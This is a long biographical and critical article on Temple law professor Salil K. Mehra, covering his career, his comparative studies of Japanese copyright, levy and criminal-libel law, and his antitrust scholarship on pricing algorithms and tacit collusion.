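# Salil K. Mehra: career and work in antitrust, Japanese law and algorithmic pricing

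## Education, legal practice and posts at Temple University

Salil K. Mehra is a professor at Temple University's Beasley School of Law in Philadelphia. He writes mainly about antitrust, the US law against cartels, monopolization and harmful mergers, which most other countries call competition law. He has also published on Japanese law since 2002, and since 2013 he has studied software that sets prices in place of human sales staff.

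Readers are most likely to look Mehra up for his work on pricing software. Algorithms now commonly set the prices of groceries, over-the-counter drugs and rental housing, as Chen notes in *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox* (2026). US courts and legislatures are working out when competitors who use such software are fixing prices. Temple Law, his employer, calls him "a leading scholar on algorithmic price-fixing" in *Faculty in the Media*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, also sought his view, putting him on a panel at its November 2018 hearing on algorithms and artificial intelligence.

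### Education and first jobs

Mehra graduated magna cum laude from Harvard in 1991 with an A.B. and a dual major in economics and in East Asian languages and civilizations. A year later he completed an M.A. in Asian studies at the University of California, Berkeley, concentrating on Japan. He graduated with honors from the University of Chicago Law School in 1995. There he worked on the law review, held an Olin Student Fellowship, joined the Order of the Coif (an honor society for top law graduates) and published a student comment on antitrust. These dates come from a CV that Mehra wrote in about 2022, which is the fullest account of his career.

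Antitrust was an unfashionable choice at the time. In an interview with Sherry (2024), in *Friel-Scanlan Lecture*, Mehra recalled that few people thought the field lively when he was a student, or for some fifteen years afterwards, and that as late as 2010 the judge and scholar Richard Posner was calling it dead. Mehra "thought there was potential in it". (He placed his student days in the late 1990s, which is a little loose for someone who graduated in 1995.)

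Mehra's first job was clerking in 1995–96 for Juan R. Torruella, then chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit. He joined the Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice through the department's honors program for new lawyers and worked there as a trial attorney from 1996 to 1997.

The Division and the FTC both enforce federal antitrust law. Both investigate monopolization, price fixing and other collusion, but the FTC brings civil cases and also protects consumers, while the Justice Department brings civil and criminal cases, according to The Regulatory Review's *Antitrust and Algorithmic Pricing* (2025). The Division therefore prosecutes criminal cartel cases, in which managers can now be sentenced to up to ten years in prison. It also reviews mergers and sues to stop those it considers harmful. Neither Mehra's CV nor Temple's biographies of him mention a case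 he worked on at the Division, so it is unclear whether he spent the year on cartels, mergers or monopolies.

From 1997 to 2000 he was a litigation associate at Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, a New York firm known for defending companies against hostile takeovers. He represented clients in antitrust, First Amendment and takeover disputes. While at the firm, he presented a paper on information and antitrust at a University of Chicago symposium in October 1999, and it was published the next year.

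### Ranks and chairs at Temple

Mehra joined the Temple law faculty in 2000 and has stayed there since.

| Years | Title |
|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | Assistant Professor of Law |
| 2003–2007 | Associate Professor of Law |
| 2007–2009 | Professor of Law |
| 2009–2014 | James E. Beasley Professor of Law |
| 2014–2018 | Professor of Law |
| 2018 or 2019–2023 | Charles B. Klein Professor in Law and Government |
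| In office by June 2026 | James E. Beasley Professor of Law, second term |

A named chair is an honor added to the rank of professor. Mehra's CV describes both of his as five-year rotating chairs, which pass to a colleague at the end of the term. His title went back to "Professor of Law" in 2014 because a term had ended, and his rank stayed the same.

The rotation also explains why biographies of Mehra give different titles. His CV lists the Klein chair, as do iLIT's *Salil K. Mehra* (2022), a page from the technology institute he co-directs, and ProMarket's *Salil Mehra*, a contributor biography on a competition policy site. All three are out of date, because Temple Law's *Current Faculty Chairs and Professorships* shows his Klein term ending in 2023, and the school's faculty directory now lists Sarah Katz in that chair. Temple Law's *Salil K. Mehra*, which must be later than the other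 biographies because it includes a prize from 2023, lists him as James E. Beasley Professor of Law. A Temple Law contact card dated 23 June 2026 is the newest dated evidence and gives the same title, so that is the title to use.

The start of the second Beasley term is less certain. Sherry introduced him in November 2024 as "Professor of Law", with no chair, and Temple's list of chair holders records only the 2009–2014 term. That list seems out of date, since it gives Craig Green as the current Klein professor and doesn't list Katz under that chair. Mehra most likely took up the Beasley chair again between late 2024 and mid-2026, though Sherry may have left out a chair. Mehra dates the start of his Klein term to 2018, while Temple dates it to 2019.

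Temple University Japan's page *Salil K. Mehra* lists him under "Past Faculty" with the Beasley title. "Past Faculty" refers to the Tokyo campus, where he was a visitor. The title is probably left over from his first term, since the latest date on the page is 2012, for a casebook on Japanese law that he co-edited.

### Teaching and prizes

Mehra's CV lists antitrust, contracts, internet law, and law and economics as his current courses. He has also taught corporations, European Union law, international intellectual property and Japanese law, according to Temple Law.

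In 2016 Mehra won Temple's university-wide Lindback Award for Distinguished Teaching. *Faculty members honored for accomplishments and contributions* (Taub, 2016) lists him as one of six winners that spring. Students quoted in the law school's notice called his teaching "epically flawless", and the notice mentioned that he quotes Spider-Man when he explains his teaching philosophy. The dean, JoAnne Epps, credited him with understanding that a professor's first duty is to the students.

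In 2023, Mehra won the Friel-Scanlan prize, the law school's award for outstanding faculty scholarship. Temple's biography misspells it "Friel-Scanlon". The winner lectures to the law school, and Mehra titled his lecture "Antitrust and AI: Price-fixing and Monopolization by Algorithm". Francis A. Scanlan, a Temple law graduate, established the lecture in 1989 in memory of Francis S. Friel and Sara G. Scanlan Friel.

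In December 2016 Mehra became co-editor of the school's business law magazine, succeeding David Hoffman, who was leaving for the University of Pennsylvania. The Temple 10-Q's announcement, *Changes at The 10-Q* (2016), describes Mehra as an expert in competition, cyberspace, intellectual property and Japanese law. Since 2020 he has also sat on the committee that plans the university's long-term goals.

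### Tokyo, the Asian law degree and the technology institute

Mehra taught at Temple's Tokyo campus in the spring and summer of 2003 and again in the spring of 2011. At Keio University's law school, also in Tokyo, he was a visiting researcher in the summer of 2006 and a visiting professor in the summer and fall of 2010 and the summer of 2011. From 2009 to 2011 he held an Abe Fellowship, which pays for research in Japan and the United States. By the end of that period he had presented his work in Japanese twice, to a research council of the Japan Fair Trade Commission, the country's antitrust agency, and at Hokkaido University.

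Japan's Center for Global Partnership and the Social Science Research Council, a New York organization that funds research, sponsored the fellowship. Mehra's CV names the Council correctly, but many biographies call it the "Social Science Research Center". The mistake appears in almost the same words in both of Temple's biographies, on the Tokyo campus's page and at ProMarket, so they probably all derive from one text. The wrong name also appears on the Council's own page about him.

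Mehra has directed Temple's LL.M. in Asian Law, a postgraduate law degree, since 2017. Students must spend a semester at a law school in Asia, a requirement that Temple University's *About the Program* describes as unique to the degree. Temple had already been offering full semesters of law study in Tokyo since 1994.

He is also a co-director of Temple's Institute for Law, Innovation and Technology (iLIT). Its executive director, Laura Bingham, said in The Temple 10-Q's *Committed to Diversity and Thought Leadership, Temple Launches New Institute For Law* (2022) that the institute aimed to bring together the university's work on law and technology and to reduce racial and gender disparities in those fields, starting with the legal profession. Much of its early work was practical, and its students have examined how local police departments buy and use new surveillance tools.

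Mehra describes himself as "Inaugural Co-Director" of the institute from 2020, but an article that iLIT carries says its activities began in the academic year 2021–22, and Bingham's announcement came in March 2022. Most likely he was appointed a year before the institute opened. Temple's biographies name one fellow co-director, Duncan Hollis, while iLIT's *Our Team* lists Bingham as a third co-director.

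Outside Temple, Mehra served on the executive committee of the Association of American Law Schools' antitrust section from 2002 to 2009 and chaired the section in 2008–09. That same year, he was academic liaison to the leadership of the American Bar Association's antitrust section. Since 2008, he has advised the International Competition Network, through which the world's antitrust agencies coordinate.

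### Price fixing and the agreement requirement

Mehra told Sherry that he divides antitrust into three areas: merger review, monopolization, and agreements in restraint of trade. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust statute, covers monopolization in Section 2 and agreements in Section 1. Mehra's work on pricing software concerns Section 1, especially its requirement that competitors have agreed on something. Competitors do not violate Section 1 merely because their prices moved together.

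Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, with no other station for miles. Each pays $3.00 a gallon for fuel. Drivers buy a total of 2,000 gallons a day at any price up to $3.40. They go to the cheaper station, or split evenly if the prices match. Competition has brought both prices down to $3.10, so each station earns 10 cents a gallon on 1,000 gallons, or $100 a day. At $3.40, each would earn $400 a day.

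If the owners agree over coffee to charge $3.40, both have committed the crime of price fixing. The prosecutor does not have to show that $3.40 was unreasonable, because the agreement itself is the offence.

Now suppose they never speak. One Monday the first owner raises the price to $3.40 and waits. The second owner could stay at $3.10 and serve every driver, which would bring in $200 a day, but only until the first owner lowered the price again. Matching the increase brings in $400 a day for as long as it lasts, so the second owner raises the price too.

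The price can then stay high even if the owners never speak. An owner who cut to $3.39 would take all the traffic and earn $780 that day, $380 more than usual. But the rival can read the sign across the road. If the rival goes back to $3.10 the next morning and the first owner has to match, each earns $300 a day less than before, which wipes out the gain within two days. Both owners can work this out in advance, so neither cuts.

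Economists call this tacit collusion, or interdependent pricing. Sellers keep prices above the competitive level by watching and responding to one another, without an agreement. This requires an oligopoly, a market with so few sellers that each considers how the others will react. In a town with forty stations, an owner who alone raised the price to $3.40 would mostly lose customers and could not count on the other thirty-nine to follow.

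Tacit collusion does not violate Section 1, partly for a practical reason. A court can order two owners to stop meeting, but it can hardly order one of them to set prices without looking at the other's, because a seller who is competing hard also checks a rival's price. A court also cannot step in merely because $3.40 is too much. Some countries' competition laws allow a finding that a price is excessive, Mehra told Sherry, but US federal law has no such concept, and the price-gouging laws of many states mostly deal with sharp increases during a declared emergency.

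Most of the argument in real cases is therefore about evidence. Cartel members rarely write their agreement down, so courts let plaintiffs prove it indirectly if they have evidence beyond parallel prices. Lawyers call these extra facts "plus factors", and Mehra connects them with *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, the 2007 decision in which the Supreme Court held that a complaint alleging parallel conduct and little else cannot go forward. His examples are secret meetings and sharing information that competitors would normally keep from each other. If each station owner had sent the other the next day's price every evening, a court could infer an agreement. Without such evidence, the drivers have no claim under Section 1, even though they pay 30 cents a gallon more than before, or $600 a day in total.

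## Comparative work on Japanese law

Before he turned to pricing software, Mehra wrote mostly about Japan. These articles belong to comparative law, the study of how different legal systems handle the same problem, and most start by observing that Japan and the United States often have similar laws but get very different results. American ideas shaped Japan's postwar constitution and parts of its commercial law, so the wording of the statutes often explains little of the difference. Mehra looks instead at enforcement, especially what it costs a plaintiff to bring a case and what the plaintiff gets by winning.

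### Fan comics and the missing lawsuits

Dojinshi are Japanese self-published comics, many of which use other authors' characters without permission. Fans trade them openly. Their biggest market, Comiket, is the largest event of its kind in the world, according to *Do We Need to Introduce Fair Use Regulations in Japan*. Bookstores sell them too, and some of the companies that run the shops and markets are listed on the stock exchange.

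Copyright owners rarely sued over doujinshi, and Mehra tried to explain why in a 2002 article, "Copyright and Comics in Japan". He argues that the law was no obstacle, because an owner could clearly win against the artist for infringement or against the shop for contributory infringement, which means helping someone else to infringe. *Legalities of Doujinshi* (Alexander, 2003) reprinted the article's abstract for readers of an anime news site.

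Winning a lawsuit over dojinshi doesn't pay for the copyright owner. Many of the artists have no money to collect. The shops do, but Japanese courts tended to award only a "reasonable royalty", roughly the fee the owner would have charged for permission. If an artist sells 500 copies of a comic at 600 yen each, and a license would have cost 10 percent of sales, the owner wins 30,000 yen, which wouldn't cover a lawyer's first few hours. Suing also does some harm to the owner's reputation, probably because the people who buy dojinshi are often the original comic's keenest readers.

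Mehra also makes the bolder claim that the industry did better because copyright owners stayed out of court. Many observers, he writes, believe that the dojinshi markets helped the whole industry by producing new ideas and developing talented artists. If they are right, each publisher would still do best by stopping the copying of its own characters while hiring artists who had learned by copying everyone else's. If lawsuits were profitable, every publisher would sue, the markets that trained these artists would disappear, and all the publishers would be worse off. In Mehra's account, Japan's weak remedies solved this collective action problem "by chance", since nobody had designed them to help comics.

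It is much less clear that tolerance caused the growth. The claim in the abstract rests on timing and on what observers believe, and the causation could easily run the other way, because popular comics attract fans who draw their own. The same weak remedies also applied to other Japanese copyright owners, so they can't by themselves explain why comics did so well. Settling the question would require comparing comics whose owners tolerated copying with comics whose owners did not, or counting how many professionals started out in dojinshi. Mehra's explanation for the missing lawsuits is better supported, because it requires only that awards be low and that owners weigh them against the cost of suing.

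The broader claim has nonetheless persisted. Hatcher notes in *Of Otakus and Fansubs* that some people treat anime as an example of an industry that grew by allowing infringement. But as foreign sales grew, Japan's economy ministry started the Manga Anime Guardians Project to prevent infringement worldwide, as *Japanese Anime and Manga Copyright Reform* recounts. Tolerating fan works while fighting piracy may be consistent, since a pirated copy of a comic competes with the original in a way that a fan's new story about its characters doesn't.

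Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor and critic of strict copyright, discusses the paper in the opening chapter of his book *Free Culture*, as Mehra notes on his CV. Mehra later tested plans for copyright reform by Lessig and other professors against Japan's experience.

### The copying levy

In the early 2000s, professors William Fisher of Harvard, Neil Netanel of UCLA and Jessica Litman of Michigan proposed legalizing music file-sharing and taxing it. Under Fisher's plan, the government would tax blank discs, MP3 players and internet access, estimate how often people copied each work, and pay the creators accordingly. Fisher expected this system to eventually replace most of copyright. Netanel's plan covered only noncommercial copying, and Litman's let copyright holders opt out.

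All these plans replace the owner's right to forbid copying with a right to payment. Lawyers call this a shift from a property rule to a liability rule. The attraction is that nobody has to negotiate. Millions of listeners can't each strike a deal with every songwriter, but a tax and a payout might roughly reproduce the deals they would have made.

In *The iPod Tax* (2008), Mehra pointed out that Japan had had a very similar system since 1993. This was a copying levy, a charge on recording devices and media whose proceeds go to copyright holders.

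The levy grew out of CD rental. From 1971, Japanese law let people copy music for private use by any means, including machines, which mattered little while a home tape recorder was the size of a small suitcase. After cassettes and CDs arrived, shops rented out CDs, sold blank cassettes and provided machines that could copy an album in minutes. In 1984 copyright holders won a ban on copying with these public machines, but the same amendment made rental legitimate. The number of shops rose from 34 in 1980 to 6,184 in 1989. Faced with the prospect of near-perfect copies on digital tape, the music industry wanted protection again. Japan's electronics manufacturers sided with the rental shops, and the levy was part of the compromise.

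When Mehra wrote, the shop price of a digital recorder included a charge of 2 percent of its base price, up to 1,000 yen (about $8), and the price of a blank disc or tape included a charge of 3 percent. The money went to a society called SARAH, which divided it among three associations representing composers, performers and record companies, and these paid their members. Copyright holders' associations proposed the rates, subject to approval by the government's Agency for Cultural Affairs. People who never copied music could claim a refund, but a lawyer who studied the system said it cost 80 yen to get 8 yen back.

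Revenue from the levy peaked at only 4 billion yen (about $33 million) in 2001, less than 1 percent of that year's CD sales of 490 billion yen. By 2005 it had dropped to 1.5 billion yen. Mehra describes this as a fall of roughly half, but by his own figures it was more than 60 percent. Listeners were moving to file-sharing and to players with hard disks, such as the iPod, neither of which the levy covered.

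Mehra gives no figures for what individual musicians received, which is a gap because the American plans depend on paying each creator according to popularity. His nearest comparison is with ASCAP and BMI, the American societies that license music to broadcasters. Fisher found that they pass on 80 to 85 percent of their revenue to writers and publishers.

### Why the panel refused the "iPod tax"

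In 2005 the Agency for Cultural Affairs asked an expert panel whether to extend the levy to hard-disk players. The panel seemed unusually likely to be sympathetic to the extension. Fourteen of its 21 members were professors, ten of them in law. Its chairman, Nobuhiro Nakayama of the University of Tokyo, went on to head the Japanese branch of Creative Commons, a nonprofit that promotes more flexible copyright.

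The argument for extending the levy was that people used these players mainly to copy music, as the panel found, and that it seemed unfair to charge for a blank disc but not for an iPod.

But a customer who bought a song online and moved it to a player would pay twice, once to the online store and once through the levy. Hard disks can also hold any kind of data, so the panel would have needed a rule for deciding which devices the levy should cover. Members also worried that consumers didn't know they were paying it. An official at the economy ministry had claimed that the managers of only one in ten consumer organizations seemed to know about the levy.

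Digital locks weakened the case further, because record companies were starting to sell music with software that blocked copying. Some members argued that if the locks worked, copyright holders no longer needed compensation for copies, and it would be wrong to charge listeners for copying they couldn't do. The panel did not reach a consensus, and the proposal failed that December. German courts, by contrast, had ruled that Germany's similar levy should extend to computers.

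Mehra blames the system's troubles on regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the officials meant to regulate it. Copyright holders are few and organized, and each stands to gain a lot, while the many buyers of blank discs lose a few yen each, so hardly any of them will bother to object.

The evidence fits public ignorance better than capture, even though the associations that received the money also proposed the rates. A captured system should have raised the equivalent of more than 1 percent of CD sales and granted the extension that copyright holders wanted. The members whom Mehra quotes complained about double payment, hidden charges and the difficulty of drawing a line, which they could have done whether or not the industry was in control.

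As a remedy, Mehra proposed that an American version of the system be a cooperative owned by the people who buy copyrighted works, with shares in proportion to each year's purchases. The cooperative would set the prices of the works itself and return part of its revenue to users every year. No company could buy control, because ownership would depend on current purchases. Users would also have a reason to demand proper accounts, since they would share in the revenue.

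Mehra anticipated the objection that users would vote for prices close to zero, and answered that the prospect of creators supplying fewer works would partly restrain them. The proposal has other difficulties. Someone who spends $100 a year and gets a 5 percent rebate has only $5 at stake, and so has little reason to read the accounts. Consumers would therefore remain scattered and inattentive under the new structure. A cooperative that sells works at set prices is also more like a shop than a levy, whereas Fisher had wanted music to be free to download.

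The cooperative Mehra recommends, in which buyers jointly set the price, also looks a lot like a buyers' cartel. He discusses the Supreme Court's 1979 decision in *Broadcast Music v. CBS*, about licenses that cover a society's whole catalog. The Court refused to treat these licenses as automatically illegal price fixing because they replaced thousands of separate negotiations. The cooperative could make a similar argument, but Mehra doesn't address the question.

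### Criminal libel online

Japanese police were already acting against unauthorized copying when Mehra wrote *Software as Crime* (2004). The paper compared how the United States and Japan might prosecute people who help others infringe copyright through file-sharing networks. Mehra predicted that American prosecutions would probably support private lawsuits and encourage more of them. In Japan, court decisions and official pronouncements had made such lawsuits less useful, so prosecutions might replace them. His 2011 paper "Keep America Exceptional!" argued that the United States should not adopt the Japanese and European approach to these prosecutions.

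He found the same pattern in libel. Mehra (2007), in *Post a Message and Go to Jail*, reported these figures from Japan's National Police Agency:

| Year | Known defamation cases | Arrests | Share of cases with an arrest | Arrests for online defamation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 101 | 110 | 95.0% | not given |
| 1999 | 107 | 112 | 87.9% | not given |
| 2000 | 266 | 235 | 77.1% | 30 |
| 2001 | 351 | 312 | 72.4% | 42 |
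| 2002 | 440 | 285 | 61.4% | 27 |
| 2003 | 488 | 286 | 59.6% | 46 |

Japanese prosecutors charged 145 people in 2003 alone. In the United States, which has more than twice Japan's population, a media advocacy group had counted 77 threatened prosecutions in 41 years. The group probably missed some obscure cases, and an arrest is not the same as a prosecution, but the gap is very large on any measure.

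The figures are weaker evidence about the internet. Arrests rose by 174 between 1999 and 2003, and online cases account for at most 46 of that increase. The internet may have played a larger part in the cases that police never solved. Mehra notes that the share of cases with an arrest fell as more people went online, perhaps because anonymous posters are hard to find.

Japanese libel law is much harder on speakers than American law. Article 230 of the 1907 Criminal Code punishes anyone who injures another person's reputation by publicly alleging facts, "regardless of whether such facts are true or false". The maximum penalty is three years in prison or a fine of 500,000 yen. Truth is a defense only if the facts concern the public interest and the speaker meant to serve it, so someone who truthfully posts that a neighbor is having an affair can commit a crime. The conditions are easier to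 meet for statements about public officials and candidates. The speaker has to prove that the statement is true, although since 1969 Japan's Supreme Court has also accepted a well-supported belief that it is.

In the United States, the burden is instead on the prosecutor, at least when the target is a public official. The Supreme Court held in *Garrison v. Louisiana* (1964) that the prosecutor must prove the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility.

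Mehra argues that defamation victims went to the police mainly because suing achieved so little. A study of Japanese judgments from 1982 to 1999 found 197 that awarded damages for defamation, 114 of them for less than 1 million yen (roughly $10,000). American awards averaged more than $500,000. Japan also had about 20,000 practicing lawyers, compared with more than a million in the United States. Websites were hard to sue successfully because they could usually avoid liability by removing a post once someone complained. 2Channel, Japan's largest online forum, was unusual in refusing to remove attacks on a veterinary hospital, and a court ordered it to pay 4 million yen.

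Mehra also offers an explanation based on social norms. He argues that people in Japan rely heavily on reputation when deciding whom to hire, marry or do business with, and that anonymous gossip makes reputation less reliable for everyone. The police step in partly to protect that informal system. He finds this ironic, because admirers of private ordering usually value it for keeping the state out. He concedes that no statistic can measure how much more the Japanese value reputation than Americans do, so this part of the argument is less firm than the part about damages.

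Mehra thought the policy was a mistake even for Japan. Arrest there is itself a severe punishment, imposed before any court has decided whether the suspect is guilty. Few defendants contest their cases, so other people learn little about what they can legally say. Police had already arrested someone for posts about a public official's "bodily defects" and electoral misconduct. Mehra wanted Japan to make civil suits more useful instead, and there were signs that it was doing so. In 2001, a judicial training institute had published a points table for damages that added 1 million yen to the award if the libel was spread on television or the internet.

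He argued that criminal libel would be even worse for the United States. Americans would gain less from it because they already have plenty of lawyers and large civil awards. Many American prosecutors are elected, unlike Japan's career prosecutors, which gives them more reason to prosecute political critics. The danger seemed real at the time because Congress had just made it a crime to "annoy" people anonymously over the internet, and no court had yet interpreted the statute.

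Japanese law has since become more punitive. In 2022, largely in response to online abuse, parliament raised the maximum penalty for insult from less than 30 days' detention to a year in prison. Insult is a separate crime that requires no factual allegation.

### A libel plaintiff's objection

Arudou Debito, a writer in Sapporo, read the abstract of Mehra's article before it was published and thought its description of Japan didn't match what he knew. He doubted that criminal law could be a "vital" tool there. He had won a libel case against 2Channel in January 2006, but nobody had paid him or deleted the posts, and the site's founder, Hiroyuki Nishimura, carried on as before. In an October 2006 blog post, *Temple U Prof*, Arudou wrote that he had never heard of an arrest for internet libel.

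Mehra replied that he had claimed only that such arrests happened, which was remarkable to readers in countries where they didn't. He wrote that enforcement probably looked "half-empty" to an unsatisfied plaintiff. Arudou found this dismissive and asked for the evidence. Mehra then sent a link to the full paper and mentioned a person in Kochi whom police had arrested in 2003 for maligning a local politician online. He also explained that Arudou's case was civil because Nishimura had provided the forum without writing the posts, and Japan had no crime of contributory libel. On enforcing the civil judgment, he wrote that scholars disagreed only about whether Japanese judges' power to issue binding orders was "weak or very weak". Arudou thanked him and said he would read the paper.

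Mehra was right about the arrests, but Arudou had a point about the word "vital", since police received 2,619 complaints about online defamation in 2003 and made only 46 arrests. Mehra writes that most police work in this area is informal, such as getting a provider to take down a post. This work may have helped more victims than the arrests did. Arudou's unpaid judgment illustrates the weak civil remedies that Mehra described.

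### Blame, and a paper on China

This work bears on an old argument about whether Japanese people sue less because of their culture or because their courts offer them less. Most of Mehra's work supports the second view. *Blaming* (Mehra, 2013), which his Abe Fellowship helped fund, gives some support to the first. He showed law students and other adults in Japan and the United States wordless cartoons of accidents with several possible causes, and asked them to mark the causes they blamed, if any. Americans were less likely to blame nothing or the overall situation, and in some of the stories they were more likely to blame a person. Mehra calls the study preliminary, and it did not test whether participants would sue.

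Mehra's one listed article on Chinese law, written with Yanbei Meng and published in 2015, is a comparative study of China's approach to essential facilities, the antitrust doctrine that a dominant firm must sometimes give rivals access to something they can't compete without. The issue has since become more pressing for foreign companies. DLA Piper's *Patents at the crossroads* (2021) describes a Chinese court's ruling that Hitachi Metals abused its dominance by refusing to license patents for rare-earth magnets to competitors.

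## The turn to pricing algorithms and the robo-seller argument

Mehra's antitrust writing began before his work on Japan, with a student paper about photocopier repairs. Over the next 18 years he wrote on antitrust only occasionally. In 2013 he began to make the argument he is now best known for, that pricing software would help sellers keep prices high without any agreement and that US law was badly equipped to stop them.

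### From copier repairs to cartel robots

The student paper, *Parts and Service Included* (1995), is easy to miss because the University of Chicago's online archive lists its author as "Kumar, Salil". It deals with *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services*, a 1992 Supreme Court case. Kodak had made it hard for independent repair firms to get parts for its machines. It argued that it had no power to overcharge for repairs, because customers would then buy another maker's copier. The Court refused to assume this. It treated the servicing of Kodak copiers as a separate market, in which the independents competed directly with Kodak, according to FindLaw's *Information Costs, Lifecycle Costs, Switching Costs, and Lock-In*. Buyers may not be able to predict a copier's lifetime cost, and once they own one, it is expensive to switch.

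Mehra returned to the case in "Information in an Antitrust Age" (2000). The talk behind that paper paired two cases about buyers who know too little, *Kodak* and *California Dental Association v. FTC*, a 1999 decision about a professional body that restricted how dentists could advertise their prices and quality.

He then spent several years writing about online communities and platforms. In 2009 he and David Hoffman published "Wikitruth Through Wikiorder", about Wikipedia. "Paradise is a Walled Garden?" (2011) returned to antitrust, and "Platforms, Teamwork and Creativity" followed in 2012.

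Mehra first presented the new idea in a talk called "Autonomous Cartel Robots: Agreement Technology and Competition Law" at GikII, a light-hearted annual workshop on law, technology and popular culture where he had spoken about Wikipedia five years earlier. GikII's *2013 Programme* lists the talk on 16 September. His CV gives 20 August 2013, which must be wrong because the workshop ran on 16 and 17 September.

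A working paper, "De-Humanizing Antitrust", followed in December 2013. By March 2015, when Temple Law School posted the abstract, Mehra had renamed it "Antitrust and the Robo-Seller: Competition in the Time of Algorithms". The *Minnesota Law Review* published it under that title in 2016. Mehra had found the same gap in US and European Union law in the working paper's abstract, but the published abstract no longer mentions Europe.

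Mehra has not said what led him from writing about copiers and Wikipedia to writing about cartels, so any link is an inference. The most likely link is how much information buyers and sellers have, since his early papers concern buyers who lack it and the robo-seller papers concern sellers who suddenly have a great deal of it, including about one another. The Wikipedia and platform papers may have contributed an interest in how people coordinate without a contract or a boss. The timing also suggests a simpler explanation, that online merchants had begun to buy pricing software.

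Mehra described his article as the first study of what this software meant for antitrust law. The claim seems fair, since in a 2015 paper the OECD secretariat called the subject "relatively new" and cited only Mehra and the co-authors Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, whose working paper came out more than a year after his.

### How software could steady high prices

A robo-seller, as Mehra uses the term, gathers and processes market data and sets prices in place of human sales staff. In *US v. Topkins* (2016), an article on the first criminal case about pricing software, he lists companies that were already selling such tools, including Feedvisor, Appeagle and Teikametrics. Their programs watched competitors' prices and automatically changed the customer's prices. Many of the techniques came from automated trading in finance. MacKay and Weinstein quote Mehra's article on the "rapid shift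 of pricing decisions" from people to algorithms in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022).

The argument starts from the premise that software notices a rival's price cut sooner than sales staff do and makes fewer mistakes in reading the market. Both advantages matter in an oligopoly. A seller who can undercut the others for months before they notice has a strong reason to do it. A seller whose sales drop may wrongly blame a rival's secret discount, cut its own price in response and start a price war.

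Mehra concludes that software will make high prices more stable, whether the sellers have formed a cartel or have never spoken. To show this, he uses Cournot's standard model of oligopoly, in which each seller chooses how much to sell and the total quantity determines the price.

### A worked example

In an example that is not Mehra's own, two sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to make. The price is 120 minus the total quantity they sell in a year.

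| Situation | A sells | B sells | Price | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 30 | 30 | 60 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| A cheats, B holds back | 45 | 30 | 45 | 2,025 | 1,350 |
| Both compete | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

If B sells 30 units, A earns *q* × (90 − *q*) by selling *q* units, so A earns the most by selling 45. Suppose both sellers compete once B notices the cheating. By cheating, A earns 225 more in the period before B notices and 200 less in every later period.

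Whether this is worth doing depends on how much A cares about the future. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a dollar that arrives one detection lag from now. Holding back is at least as good as cheating if

1,800 / (1 − δ) ≥ 2,025 + 1,600δ / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 225/425, or about 0.53.

Suppose both sellers value a dollar next year at 50 cents today. If B takes a year to notice, δ is 0.5. A gains 225 by cheating, and the later losses are worth only 200 today, so the collusion breaks down. If B notices within a month, δ is the twelfth root of 0.5, or about 0.94. Cheating then gains A only 18.75, while the later losses are worth about 280 today, so A keeps to the high price.

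This supports Mehra's claim about speed, but only because these sellers are extremely impatient. If they valued next year's dollar at 90 cents, which is more usual for a business, the collusion would survive a detection lag of six years. Human sales staff can detect cheating within that time, so in a market this simple, faster detection would rarely determine whether collusion survives.

Avoiding mistakes may matter more. Suppose the 90-cent sellers take a year to detect cheating, and each year there is a 45 percent chance that one of them mistakes a slump in demand for cheating and ends the collusion for good. Each seller then multiplies 0.9 by the 55 percent chance that the collusion survives the year. The result is just under 0.50, so cheating pays. If software reduced the chance of a mistake to 10 percent, the result would be 0.81, and the high price would hold.

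### Does speed also help the cheat?

Software speeds up both price cuts and their detection, but if both sellers are equally fast, it hurts a cheat more than it helps. A cheat's gain depends on how much it can sell before the rival responds. Being able to cut the price at noon instead of next Monday is worth little if the rival matches the cut at 12:01.

Speed is less of a deterrent when one sale is very large or the discount is secret. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture describes how members of the American railroad cartel of the 1880s could learn exactly how much grain each of them carried by paying people to count the cars leaving Chicago. But they couldn't see whether a rival was secretly charging less than the agreed rate, for example 30 cents per hundred pounds. Online, prices are often easier to observe than quantities. Software can read a listed price, but not a private discount code or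 the number of units sold.

Software can also start price wars. If two merchants each tell their software to undercut the other by a cent, the price may fall to its floor in an afternoon. Cheap market data also helps newcomers find overpriced products. Mehra qualifies his prediction with "all things being equal", and price wars and competition from newcomers are among the things that may not be equal.

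The model leaves out how the sellers reach the high price. Competing every year and earning 1,600 is also a stable outcome, and two sellers who have never spoken may stay there. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, argued that antitrust scholars regularly overestimated how well machine learning could solve this coordination problem, and that the simulations supporting their view used markets too simple to raise the usual difficulties. That was a reasonable criticism of the software Mehra was writing about, but it has little bearing on today's far more capable systems.

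Prices may rise even if nobody colludes. MacKay and Weinstein argue that a single firm with better pricing software can raise prices across a competitive market. For example, slower rivals may stop cutting prices once they learn that the firm will respond to any cut within minutes. If MacKay and Weinstein are right, Mehra's conclusion that software can harm consumers without breaking antitrust law applies to more markets than he claimed.

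The claim about detection is most convincing for markets with few sellers, public prices and small, frequent purchases, such as petrol retailing. It is less convincing where suppliers bid for one big contract a year.

### Posner, Turner and the agreement requirement

Mehra says that if software keeps prices high and stable, the law mostly can't do anything about it, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. He relies on a 1960s debate between two professors, Donald Turner and Richard Posner.

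Turner, a Harvard professor who later ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argued in 1962 that sellers in an oligopoly behave much like any other sellers. All sellers charge what pays best in the circumstances, which in an oligopoly include rivals' likely reactions. He also saw no workable remedy, since a court would have to make firms ignore their rivals or else set the prices itself. If an oligopoly did serious harm, Turner preferred to break up the firms.

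Posner replied in 1969 that having few sellers does not automatically lead to high prices. Each seller has to choose to hold back and trust the others to do the same. A firm that raises its price is in effect making an offer, and a rival accepts it by following. Because the firms choose to do this, Posner thought the threat of punishment could deter them, as it deters an ordinary cartel. By Mehra's account, Posner regarded whether the firms had an agreement as a legal formality that had little to do with whether consumers were worse off.

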